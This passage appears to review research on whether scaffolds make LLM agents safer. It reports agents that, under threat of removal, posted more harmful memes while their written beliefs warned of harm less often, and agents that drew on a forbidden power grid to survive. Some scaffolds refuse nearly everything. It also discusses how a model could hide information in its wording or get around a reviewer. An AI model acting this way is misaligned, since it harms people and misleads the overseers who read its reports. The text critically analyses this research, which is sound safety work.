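*Capabilities and alignment of LLM cognitive architectures* (Herd, 2023) makes a similar case with more reservations. Herd suggested that users include harm minimisation among an agent's top-level goals, and that the scaffold repeat such goals often enough to guide the agent's behaviour. Herd also called the approach "not a complete solution for alignment" and warned that a model might hide information in its wording, that transcripts would soon grow too long for people to read, and that an agent's interpretation of its goals could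 drift as it learned.

Herd has since revised part of this view. In *My research agenda and work* (2026), Herd writes that the early focus on scaffolding was "largely wrong about speed and ordering", because AutoGPT and similar agents didn't quickly become useful. Herd still expects written goals to play a part, and notes that coding agents already keep lists of subgoals and reinsert the current ones into the prompt.

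An agent that faithfully pursues written goals will also pursue harmful ones if they are written. A critic, Yum, argues that solving alignment could therefore make people less safe overall by giving malicious users better tools. Kirk-Giannini shares many of Yum's concerns but replies that the original claim was only about losing control of AI.

### A separate review before acting

Herd's second proposal, in *Internal independent review for language model agent alignment* (2023), is to have another copy of the model check each plan before the agent acts on it. One version works like this:

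1. The agent writes a plan.
2. The scaffold starts a fresh copy of the model, without the earlier conversation, and asks how the plan could fail and what its worst side effect might be.
3. Other fresh copies estimate how likely each bad outcome is, and ordinary code averages their estimates.
4. If the likely harm exceeds a set limit, the agent revises the plan or asks a person.

The reviewer starts fresh because a model that has just reasoned its way to a plan is likely to approve it. *System 2 Alignment* (2025), also by Herd, compares this to asking people to review their own plans. The review also takes little extra work to add, since developers already want to catch plans that won't work. Herd describes the automatic modes of the coding agents Claude Code and Codex as minimal versions of the idea.

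A reviewer can judge a proposed action even if the agent's stated reasons are unreliable. However, it must not share the agent's mistakes:

P(bad action happens) = P(agent proposes it) × P(reviewer misses it, given that the agent proposed it)

Suppose the train agent proposes a wrong booking 5% of the time and the reviewer misses a tenth of these. Then only 0.5% of bookings go wrong. But if a British user writes 04/12 for 4 December and the model reads it as 12 April, a reviewer that is a fresh copy of the same model will probably misread it too, and so would miss nearly all such errors. Using a different model as the reviewer helps only to the extent that it makes different mistakes.

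Herd lists other weaknesses. A plan can contain text that sways the reviewer, such as a claim that the plan is very safe and beneficial. Developers will want to make a reviewer less strict if it blocks too much. In a 2026 post, Herd adds that a highly intelligent base model could probably get around the review, though the review might still be useful alongside other safeguards.

### Understandable steps or end-to-end training

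Two agents might book trains equally well for different reasons. One combines a modest model with written plans, searches and checks. The other uses a stronger model that its developers trained end to end, by rewarding a whole sequence of steps according to the final result.

One argument for scaffolding is that, at a given level of ability, an agent is safer when more of that ability comes from its scaffold, because people designed the scaffold's parts and can inspect them. If the model chooses each step by predicting what a person would approve of, it has no numerical target to exploit. An agent that relies more on its scaffold can also use a weaker model, which may be less capable of forming and concealing a plan of its own.

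This argument holds only if the text passed between steps reflects what influenced the action. End-to-end training puts that at risk, and developers can apply it to scaffolded agents too. Herd warns in *System 2 Alignment* that intensive reinforcement learning could drive useful reasoning "underground", leaving written steps that have little to do with the model's computation. Developers already train reasoning models this way, so putting one inside a readable scaffold gives only part of the proposed benefit.

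A reader replying to Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini asked whether language agents would be too slow to compete. The reader also recalled that Paul Christiano, while working on a related approach called IDA, worried about attacks on the base model and proposed defences with significant drawbacks. A readable scaffold doesn't remove the risk of such attacks, because an attacker who controls the base model's output can also control the plans it writes.

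### Stated beliefs under pressure in MemeEconomy

*MemeEconomy* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, 2026) tested how an agent's written beliefs and desires relate to its choices. Ten models invested in memes in a simulated social media market. In each round, the agent read a news article and an online discussion about a real event, chose a meme and a community to post it in, and earned or lost points called karma. The options ranged from good jokes to harmful memes, which used slurs, mocked traits such as disability or religion, presented false claims as fact, or promoted harm.

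Before each choice, the agent filled in a belief field describing the event and the meme, a desire field ranking its priorities, and an intention field giving its choice. In the high-pressure condition, the prompt included a target of 50,000 karma, a warning that the agent would be removed from the simulation if it missed the target, and a description of a run of losses as the agent's fault.

These are the results for five of the models. The last two columns give the share of harmful choices for which the belief field contained a warning word, such as "offensive" or "risky":

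| Model | Harmful choices, normal | Harmful choices, pressure | Warning given, normal | Warning given, pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 39% | 61% | 100% | 43% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 26% | 45% | 100% | 46% |
| Mistral Large | 38% | 55% | 55% | 31% |
| Qwen3-235B | 31% | 58% | 100% | 90% |
| Gemma3-27B | 72% | 85% | 29% | 39% |

All ten models chose harmful memes more often under pressure, by an average of 14.8 percentage points. Nine of the ten also gave fewer warnings of harm, and the average warning rate fell from 73% to 47%. Someone reading only the agents' beliefs would have seen fewer warnings as the agents' behaviour got worse.

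The figures for single models are less certain than they look. Sakib and colleagues say they used 98 events, but GPT-5.1's percentages match 9 and 14 harmful choices out of 23, and no whole number out of 98. With only 23 rounds per condition, the increase from 9 to 14 could be chance. Chance is a much less likely explanation for the agreement among all ten models (p = 0.002). If these counts are right, GPT-5.1's warnings would have fallen from 9 out of 9 to 6 out of 14, which is also unlikely to be chance (p ≈ 0.007).

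A further experiment with three models varied each part of the pressure separately. Telling agents to maximise karma, threatening them or raising the target didn't increase harmful choices. Adding the elimination rule raised the rate from 29.6% to 38.8%, even when the rule was stated in calm language. Harmful choices were also a poor strategy, because moderators removed some harmful memes and fined the agent. On average, the best harmful meme was worth only about half as much as the best joke.

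Sakib and colleagues also removed the belief, desire and intention fields for two models. The effect of pressure shrank from 21.7 to 15.6 points for GPT-5.1 and stayed at about 19 points for Gemini 3 Flash. The fields therefore didn't cause the problem, but these results also provide no evidence that writing out beliefs and desires protected the agents from the pressure.

### How much the written fields concealed

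The measure of warnings is crude. It searches for about thirty words and word fragments, so "ban" also matches "banter", and a remark that moderators might remove a meme counts as acknowledging harm. It agreed only moderately with a panel of three language model judges (κ = 0.49, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Sakib and colleagues examined 380 of the harmful choices by hand and considered 228 merely edgy, so there was sometimes little harm to acknowledge.

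The measure also leaves out the desire field, where the agents were more open. Under pressure, they listed karma as their first priority from the start. Anyone who read the whole record could have seen what was driving their choices. This partly supports the argument for readable goals, but it also shows that one field can look reassuring when another doesn't.

Two other comparisons help to separate recognising harm from reporting it. When Sakib and colleagues showed models 92 memes and asked only whether each was harmful, the models said yes to 81. Agents under pressure in the market gave warnings about 49 of the same memes. Part of that gap may come from the question, since the belief field asked for a general assessment of the meme. When three models advised a client instead of investing for themselves, they gave warnings 12.6 points more often but also recommended harmful memes 9.1 points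 more often. The number of warnings therefore isn't a good measure of how safely an agent behaves.

Sakib and colleagues also tested models as reviewers that could block a post after seeing the agent's written fields, the meme and the community's rules. GPT-5.1 caught a third of the harmful choices, while Qwen3-235B and Gemini 3 Flash caught half. The published percentages are consistent with a sample of just 19 decisions, six of them harmful, so the true rates could be quite different. All three models had also chosen harmful memes when acting as agents, but the test can't show whether they missed harmful choices as reviewers because they shared the agents' errors.

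A small model trained on the simulation's records did far better, with 97.5% of its decisions correct, but its input included the meme's category, which determined the right answer. On Hateful Memes, an outside dataset, it was right 76% of the time.

### Questionnaires about what a model would do

Many safety tests describe a situation to a language model, ask what it would do, and score its answer. In *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) argue that such answers are unlikely to represent the behaviour of an agent built on the same model. A questionnaire about extraversion is valid only if people with high scores behave in a more extraverted way. Similarly, these safety tests are valid for agents only if a model's answers carry over to its actions inside a scaffold, an assumption Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young call scaffold-generalization.

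They give four reasons for doubt. Compared with a model answering a questionnaire, an agent receives different inputs, has different possible actions, interacts with its environment over time and processes information differently. In one of their examples, a model reads in a questionnaire that its developer will replace it tomorrow and that it could secretly copy itself, and has to answer whether it would. An agent working at that company might find only an email about an upgrade, among lunch plans and a fire safety policy. It would have to work out for itself that the email concerned its own replacement and that it could copy itself. It might also be able to do anything a person can do with a keyboard and mouse, instead of choosing between two answers.

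Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young call their evidence preliminary and say the question is still open. Some tendencies may well carry over from answers to actions, but it is risky to assume so, because in MemeEconomy, models that readily called memes harmful when asked still posted many of them.

A base model that gives safe answers may act badly once it has a memory, a plan and tools, and one that gives worrying answers may be harmless when a good reviewer checks its output. Asking the train agent's base model whether it would respect a £60 limit therefore can't replace testing the full agent with that limit, a sold-out £52 train and a working payment card.

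## Are scaffolded agents measurably safer?

Some scaffolded agents are measurably safer, depending on the scaffold, the model and the test. General-purpose scaffolds have left average safety scores almost unchanged or lowered them, while a few components designed for safety have raised them substantially. Researchers have rarely removed a psychological module, such as a simulated conscience, and then measured how much harm the agent does.

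### General scaffolds on four safety tests

The largest comparison comes from Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, who registered the hypotheses and main analysis before collecting data. Six models from February 2026, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Llama 4 Maverick, answered the same questions in four ways:

- **Direct:** one call with the question and standard instructions.
- **ReAct:** the model reasons first and can use a calculator, a scratchpad or a text search of its own prompt.
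- **Multi-agent:** the model answers, another copy of it criticises the answer as a safety reviewer would, and the first copy may revise once.
- **Map-reduce:** one call splits the question into sub-questions, separate calls ("workers") answer one each, and a final call combines their answers.

The questions came from four benchmarks. BBQ tests for social bias, and TruthfulQA for belief in common misconceptions. A set of opinion questions tests for sycophancy, meaning agreement with whatever the user seems to think. XSTest and OR-Bench, which Gringras combined, test whether a model refuses harmful requests without also refusing harmless ones that sound similar. These are the results for 60,112 scored answers:

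| Scaffold | Safe answers | Change in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 75.9% | – | – |
| ReAct | 75.1% | −0.8 | −1.2 to −0.2 |
| Multi-agent | 75.0% | −0.8 | −1.5 to −0.2 |
| Map-reduce | 68.6% | −7.3 | −8.1 to −6.4 |

Gringras decided in advance to treat differences of less than 2 points as negligible, and ReAct and the multi-agent scaffold both stayed within that margin. Map-reduce caused about one extra failure for every 14 questions.

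The ReAct result is less informative than it looks because the scaffold called the model again only if it used a tool, which happened in 24% of the runs with a record of tool use. In the other runs, the "agent" was a single model call with extra instructions.

The study also departed from its registered plan in a few places. Gringras replaced the original sycophancy questions because they turned out to test factual knowledge about AI. Gringras also built the test software mainly with Opus 4.6, one of the models under test, but map-reduce still shows a loss of 5.6 points when that model's results are excluded.

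### A question that loses its answer options

Part of the map-reduce loss comes from a change in what the test measured. In an invented question in the style of BBQ, Mr Shah, who is 78, and his grandson were buying a train ticket on a phone, and the model is asked who found the app confusing. The options are (a) Mr Shah, (b) the grandson and (c) not enough information, which is the unbiased answer.

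In a direct call, the model sees all three options. Under map-reduce, one worker might receive only the sub-question "Who is more likely to find an app confusing, an older man or his grandson?" Without option (c), it will probably choose the older man. The final call receives the full question and its options, but also the worker's confident answer. When Gringras traced 150 map-reduce runs, answer options appeared in 75 of the original questions but in no more than five of the prompts at any worker position.

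Gringras then added the options to every worker's prompt, using 100 questions from BBQ and 100 from TruthfulQA. The table gives the number of safe answers out of 200:

| Model | Direct | Map-reduce | Map-reduce with options restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 189 | 157 | 186 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 162 | 101 | 141 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 169 | 134 | 156 |
| GPT-5.2 | 176 | 146 | 158 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 158 | 143 | 143 |

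Across the five models combined, the options recovered about 60% of the loss. Some of that recovery may have come from the accompanying instruction to consider the options. In a separate experiment, scores on the same safety questions differed by about 5 to 20 points between multiple-choice and open-ended forms. Gringras scored the two forms by different methods, so this difference also doesn't measure a change in how safe the model is.

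The loss still matters in practice because anyone using this scaffold for such questions would get worse answers. A psychological scaffold that passes summaries from one module to the next could lose information in the same way. If the train agent's planner receives "find a Friday train" without the £60 limit, it may choose a ticket that costs more than that.

### Averages that hide opposite changes

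Map-reduce changed the average sycophancy score by only 0.4 points, but the models moved in opposite directions. These are the shares of answers that resisted the user's opinion:

| Model | Direct | Multi-agent | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 49.0% | 50.2% | 32.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.5% | 45.5% | 45.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6% | 37.0% | 30.4% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2% | 31.8% | 33.4% |
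| Llama 4 Maverick | 11.0% | 15.6% | 29.8% |

Opus lost 16.8 points and Llama gained 18.8 on the same questions. Gemini 3 Pro is missing because the provider supplied an older version for this benchmark. The difference may be because some sub-questions repeated the user's politics, values or opinions. About half of Opus's sets of sub-questions did this, compared with a quarter of Llama's. Across all five models, 75% of answers were sycophantic when the sub-questions repeated such details and 60% when they didn't. This is only a correlation, and Gringras looked for it after seeing the results.

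The refusal benchmark also combines good and bad changes in one score. Map-reduce raised that score by 8.4 points. GPT-5.2's refusal rate on harmless requests fell from 57% to 37%, which is an improvement, but Llama 4's refusal rate on harmful requests fell from 94% to 83%.

Gringras calculates that the choice of scaffold explains 0.5% of the variation in whether an answer was safe, while the choice of benchmark explains 15.1%. The benchmark share is large partly because the tests differ so much in difficulty. With direct calls, the models gave safe answers to 91% of the BBQ questions but only 34% of the sycophancy questions.

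The 0.5% figure understates how much scaffolds matter. Each answer is scored as either safe or unsafe, so results vary a lot from question to question in ways no scaffold could explain. Four conditions with exactly the average scores above would account for only about 0.4% of the total variation, even though one of them causes an extra failure every 14 questions.

This evidence bears only indirectly on psychological scaffolds, because none of the three scaffolds had a lasting memory, persistent intentions or a self-model, and the models answered questions instead of taking actions. The multi-agent critic comes closest to a psychological scaffold, since it resembles both a reflection step and the independent review that Herd proposed.

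### A critic built from the same model

The critic's small average effect combined gains and losses. The critic raised scores by 4.1 points on TruthfulQA and 2.1 on sycophancy. On BBQ, it raised accuracy on ambiguous questions from 96.8% to 98.6%, but lowered accuracy from 84.9% to 67.9% when the passage contained the answer.

Gringras ran a further experiment that helps explain this pattern. The scaffold always made four calls, but the instructions for checking the answer ranged from minimal to aggressive. Aggressive checks for bias lowered BBQ scores in all six models, by 2 to 22 points. When told to look hard for bias, models more often answered "not enough information" even if the passage gave the answer. Aggressive checks for misconceptions raised TruthfulQA scores in all six models, by up to 19 points. With minimal instructions, the same number of calls changed BBQ scores by less than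 4 points, so the wording of the review mattered more than the extra calls.

*A Sober Look at Agentic Misalignment in Automated Workflows* (Ye, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model can review its own team of agents. Software assigned roles to several copies of a model, which worked on a task together. A reviewer then read the record of their work, identified the agent and step responsible for any failure, and suggested a correction. The reviewer was either the same model or a separate 4-billion-parameter model trained on annotated examples of failed teamwork.

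Ye and colleagues use "misalignment" in an unusual sense. They look for a *decisive error*, a step in a failed run where a different action would have led to success, and call it misalignment if the agent followed a generic idea of a good action instead of the one its role required. Their tests measured success at coding, data analysis, science and mathematics, not harm, so a team that completed a harmful task would count as aligned.

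The self-reviewing model tended to give high ratings even to failed runs. It also turned correct answers into wrong ones more often than the specialised reviewer did. These are the success rates for a team built on GPT-4o:

| Review | Coding | Data analysis | Chemistry | Competition mathematics | Average gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.5% | 30.7% | 70.7% | 23.3% | – |
| Plain retry | 92.1% | 31.5% | 71.2% | 22.0% | 0.2 |
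| Generic feedback | 93.0% | 32.3% | 72.0% | 24.0% | 1.3 |
| By the same model | 94.5% | 27.7% | 65.9% | 30.0% | 0.5 |
| By the specialised model | 96.3% | 35.0% | 73.2% | 40.0% | 7.1 |

This table includes controls that many reflection studies lack, and self-review did no better than generic feedback. But more than half of the specialised reviewer's average gain comes from the mathematics test, where the gain was five more problems out of 30. The paper's main results also list 31.2% for data analysis with the specialised reviewer, not 35.0%, which would reduce the average gain to 6.1 points.

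The wider results are more convincing. Ye and colleagues tried five base models on six tests. The specialised reviewer improved on the unreviewed team in 26 of the 30 comparisons and did worse in one. Self-review improved on the unreviewed team in 16 and did worse in 12. The base models, from Claude 3 Haiku to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, are all old, and newer ones may review their own work better.

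These results fit the concern that a reviewer will share the agent's mistakes. However, the specialised reviewer was a different model and was also trained for the job, so the comparison can't show which difference mattered. On a separate test, it correctly identified the decisive step in a failed run only 33% of the time, compared with 31% for GPT-4o. Its training data included runs on tasks from the benchmark used in that test, so even this small lead may be overstated.

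### Searching for safer scaffolds

A developer can search through many scaffolds and keep the safest, instead of adding one module. *AgentBreeder* (Rosser and Foerster, 2025) started with seven published designs, including debate and self-refinement, all running on GPT-4o mini. In each of 20 rounds, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote ten new scaffolds as Python programs by altering or combining the best so far. The search kept the designs with the best trade-offs between safety and capability scores.

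Safety here meant the share of acceptable answers to prompts designed to provoke harmful ones. A language model judged the answers against questions drawn from Anthropic's published principles for Claude. Rosser and Foerster ran the search three times, each with a different capability test, and checked the results on new questions:

| Capability test | Safety, best original | Safety, new scaffold | Capability, best original | Capability, new scaffold |
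|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading) | 40.8% | 86.0% | 78.0% | 62.0% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 40.8% | 84.4% | 81.6% | 84.0% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 40.8% | 49.2% | 32.4% | 36.8% |

The reported average safety "uplift" of 79.4% is a relative increase. The three gains are 111%, 107% and 21% of the original 40.8%, or an average of 32.4 percentage points. That is still a large improvement, and the searches achieved it without changing the model's weights.

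Rosser and Foerster also say that capability held steady or improved. That is true for two of the searches, but on the reading test the safer scaffold scored 16 points below the best original. It also scored 9 points below the original with the highest safety score, so the drop doesn't depend on comparing it with the most capable one.

Some scaffolds got high safety scores by refusing almost everything. One scored 95.2% for safety but only 49.6% on a separate helpfulness test, where the original designs scored 85% to 87%. Rosser and Foerster excluded that scaffold from their headline result. The selected MMLU scaffold was also somewhat less helpful than the original designs, scoring 76%.

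The safety scores may be less stable than their margins of error suggest. In one set of tests, the original design that assigns roles to several agents gave safe answers 18.0% of the time. Another set used the same questions but counted unsafe answers, and 46.4% of that design's answers were unsafe, which implies that 53.6% were safe. For each of the other six original designs, the rate of safe answers differed by less than eight points between the two sets.

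Rosser and Foerster also searched for unsafe scaffolds and concluded that these are easier to find than safe ones. The evidence for this is weak. The worst original scaffold gave unsafe answers 76.8% of the time and the worst new one 81.6%, a difference that could be due to chance (p ≈ 0.19).

Later searches have focused on the safety of agents' actions rather than their answers. *Evolution Under Fire* (2026) reports that a scaffold found by such a search resisted attacks better in all three environments of one benchmark, with a similar task completion rate. *SHE* (2026) searches over separate safety components, including rules, tool policies and a "safety memory". Neither kind of search depends on a psychological theory. The results show that a scaffold can make a model safer, but not that memory, reflection or emotion is the reason.

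### A trained corrector before each action

An agent can look safe because it refuses too much. *AgentBoundary* (Yang, Mi and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses matched versions of each task that involve the same tools. One version looks risky but is permitted, while another looks routine but requires something the agent has no permission to do.

A risky-looking task for the train agent might be to cancel twelve tickets in other people's names, when the records show that all twelve travellers asked for this. A routine-looking task might be to send an itinerary to a colleague, when the records show that the traveller has forbidden it. An agent has to check the records to get both right.

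GPT-5.5 avoided 99.5% of the unauthorised actions but completed only 28.7% of the authorised tasks. Running it in Codex, a coding agent, made little difference. The model completed 36.6% of the authorised tasks in OpenClaw, a scaffold that pushes it to keep using tools until it finishes, and was just as safe.

Yang and colleagues then added a corrector, a separate model with 14 billion parameters. Before each action, the corrector reads the agent's current written thought together with the task, the names of the tools and the history. It rewrites the thought if necessary, and the agent chooses its action again from the new version. As a control, Yang and colleagues used the same wrapper without training it for the task. Each cell gives the share of authorised tasks completed, followed by the share of unauthorised tasks handled safely:

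| Base model | No corrector | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 28.7% / 99.5% | 46.7% / 87.6% | 57.8% / 99.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 36.6% / 91.2% | 56.4% / 89.7% | 58.9% / 95.9% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 23.7% / 87.2% | 38.9% / 88.6% | 55.6% / 97.0% |
| Nemotron Nano 9B | 38.5% / 83.5% | 41.9% / 83.9% | 50.8% / 94.1% |

The untrained wrapper raised the completion of authorised tasks by an average of 14 points, and training added another 10. The safety gain came entirely from training. The untrained wrapper lowered the average safety score by 3 points, mainly because GPT-5.5's score fell sharply, while the trained corrector scored 9 points higher than the untrained one.

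In a broader test of ten combinations of model and scaffold, the trained corrector raised authorised completion by 18.2 points and safety on unauthorised tasks by 5.4 points. A separate guard program that could only block tool calls raised safety by at least 7 points for three of the four models in the table, but it reduced authorised completion with GPT-5.5 to 18.2%.

This is some of the best evidence that a component around a model can make its actions safer without simply making it more cautious. It also supports one premise of the argument for readable agents, because changing an agent's written thought changed its actions. However, the module learned to recognise permission from training examples, not from a theory of self-control.

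These results have limits. Yang and colleagues trained the corrector on tasks built in the same way as the test tasks, although none came from the same families. Language models simulated the tools and judged the results. The corrector also lowered GPT-5.5's overall safety score across the four kinds of task from 99.4% to 95.5%, although its score on the routine-looking unauthorised tasks did not change.

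### A simulated conscience

Two studies have tested moral modules by removing them. *Emergent Relational Order in LLM Agent Societies* (2026) describes BDI agents with one module for perceiving emotion and another, the "Ethical Resonator", for making moral judgements. The experiment removed each module separately and both together, with five random seeds per version. It measured how the agents formed relationships, not whether they caused less harm.

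*Survival at Any Cost?* (Mohammadi and Yavari, 2025) comes much closer to testing safety. Four copies of a model play characters who must survive for 13 turns, and each loses one unit of power per turn. They can draw from a shared battery, give power to one another, or take ten units from a forbidden grid. The prompt says that the grid supplies hospitals and homes and that using it harms people directly. When power is scarce, all four can still survive if they share the battery equally.

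The conscience consists of two numbers, labelled cortisol and endorphin. Cortisol stands for guilt and rises when an agent uses the grid. Endorphin stands for satisfaction and rises when an agent gives away power or joins the others at a discussion table. When a number passes a threshold, the scaffold adds a sentence to the agent's prompt, which for guilt states that the agent feels guilty and has an impulse to put things right.

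Mohammadi and Yavari tested the module on two of the models that had used the grid most. When power was scarce, it reduced Gemini 2.0 Flash's rate of grid use, adjusted for how long the agents survived, from 0.69 to about 0.16, and Qwen 2.5 72B's from 0.60 to 0.13. When they ran the module with only guilt or only satisfaction, each component had a statistically significant effect on the agents' behaviour.

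They also compared the module with a prompt that contained the same moral and emotional directions from the start. A further version saved a dated memory of each violation and the guilt that followed. These are the average numbers of grid uses per game, over what appear to be ten games per condition:

| Model and power supply | Directions in the prompt | Conscience module | Conscience module with memory |
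|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, scarce | 8.5 | 8.2 | 5.7 |
| Gemini, medium | 7.3 | 6.5 | 4.7 |
| Gemini, plentiful | 2.7 | 4.8 | 3.9 |
| Qwen, scarce | 20.8 | 6.9 | 3.9 |
| Qwen, medium | 5.7 | 5.7 | 1.8 |
| Qwen, plentiful | 1.8 | 3.6 | 0.9 |

Without memory, the module was clearly far more effective than the prompt in only one of the six comparisons, Qwen with scarce power, although Mohammadi and Yavari describe the prompt as far less effective. With plentiful power, the prompt did better than the module without memory for both models. The module with memory beat the prompt in five of the six comparisons, so the record of past violations may be its more useful part.

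The experiment can't show whether the emotion matters, because the guilt sentence also identifies the agent's mistake just after a violation. A neutral reminder at the same moment, such as "You used the forbidden grid, which harms people", might work equally well and would be the matched control for guilt.

The module also acts too late to prevent the first violation. With memory and scarce power, Qwen's agents used the grid 3.9 times per game on average, with very little variation. This fits a pattern in which each of the four agents used it once and then stopped. In a real system, one such action could cause serious harm.

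Some models didn't need the module. Claude 3.5 Haiku almost never used the grid, even when power was scarce. The code already identifies the forbidden action to raise the guilt level, so a developer could simply have the code block that action, as with the train agent's £60 limit. A conscience would be more useful if it could recognise harms nobody had listed in advance, which Mohammadi and Yavari leave to future work.
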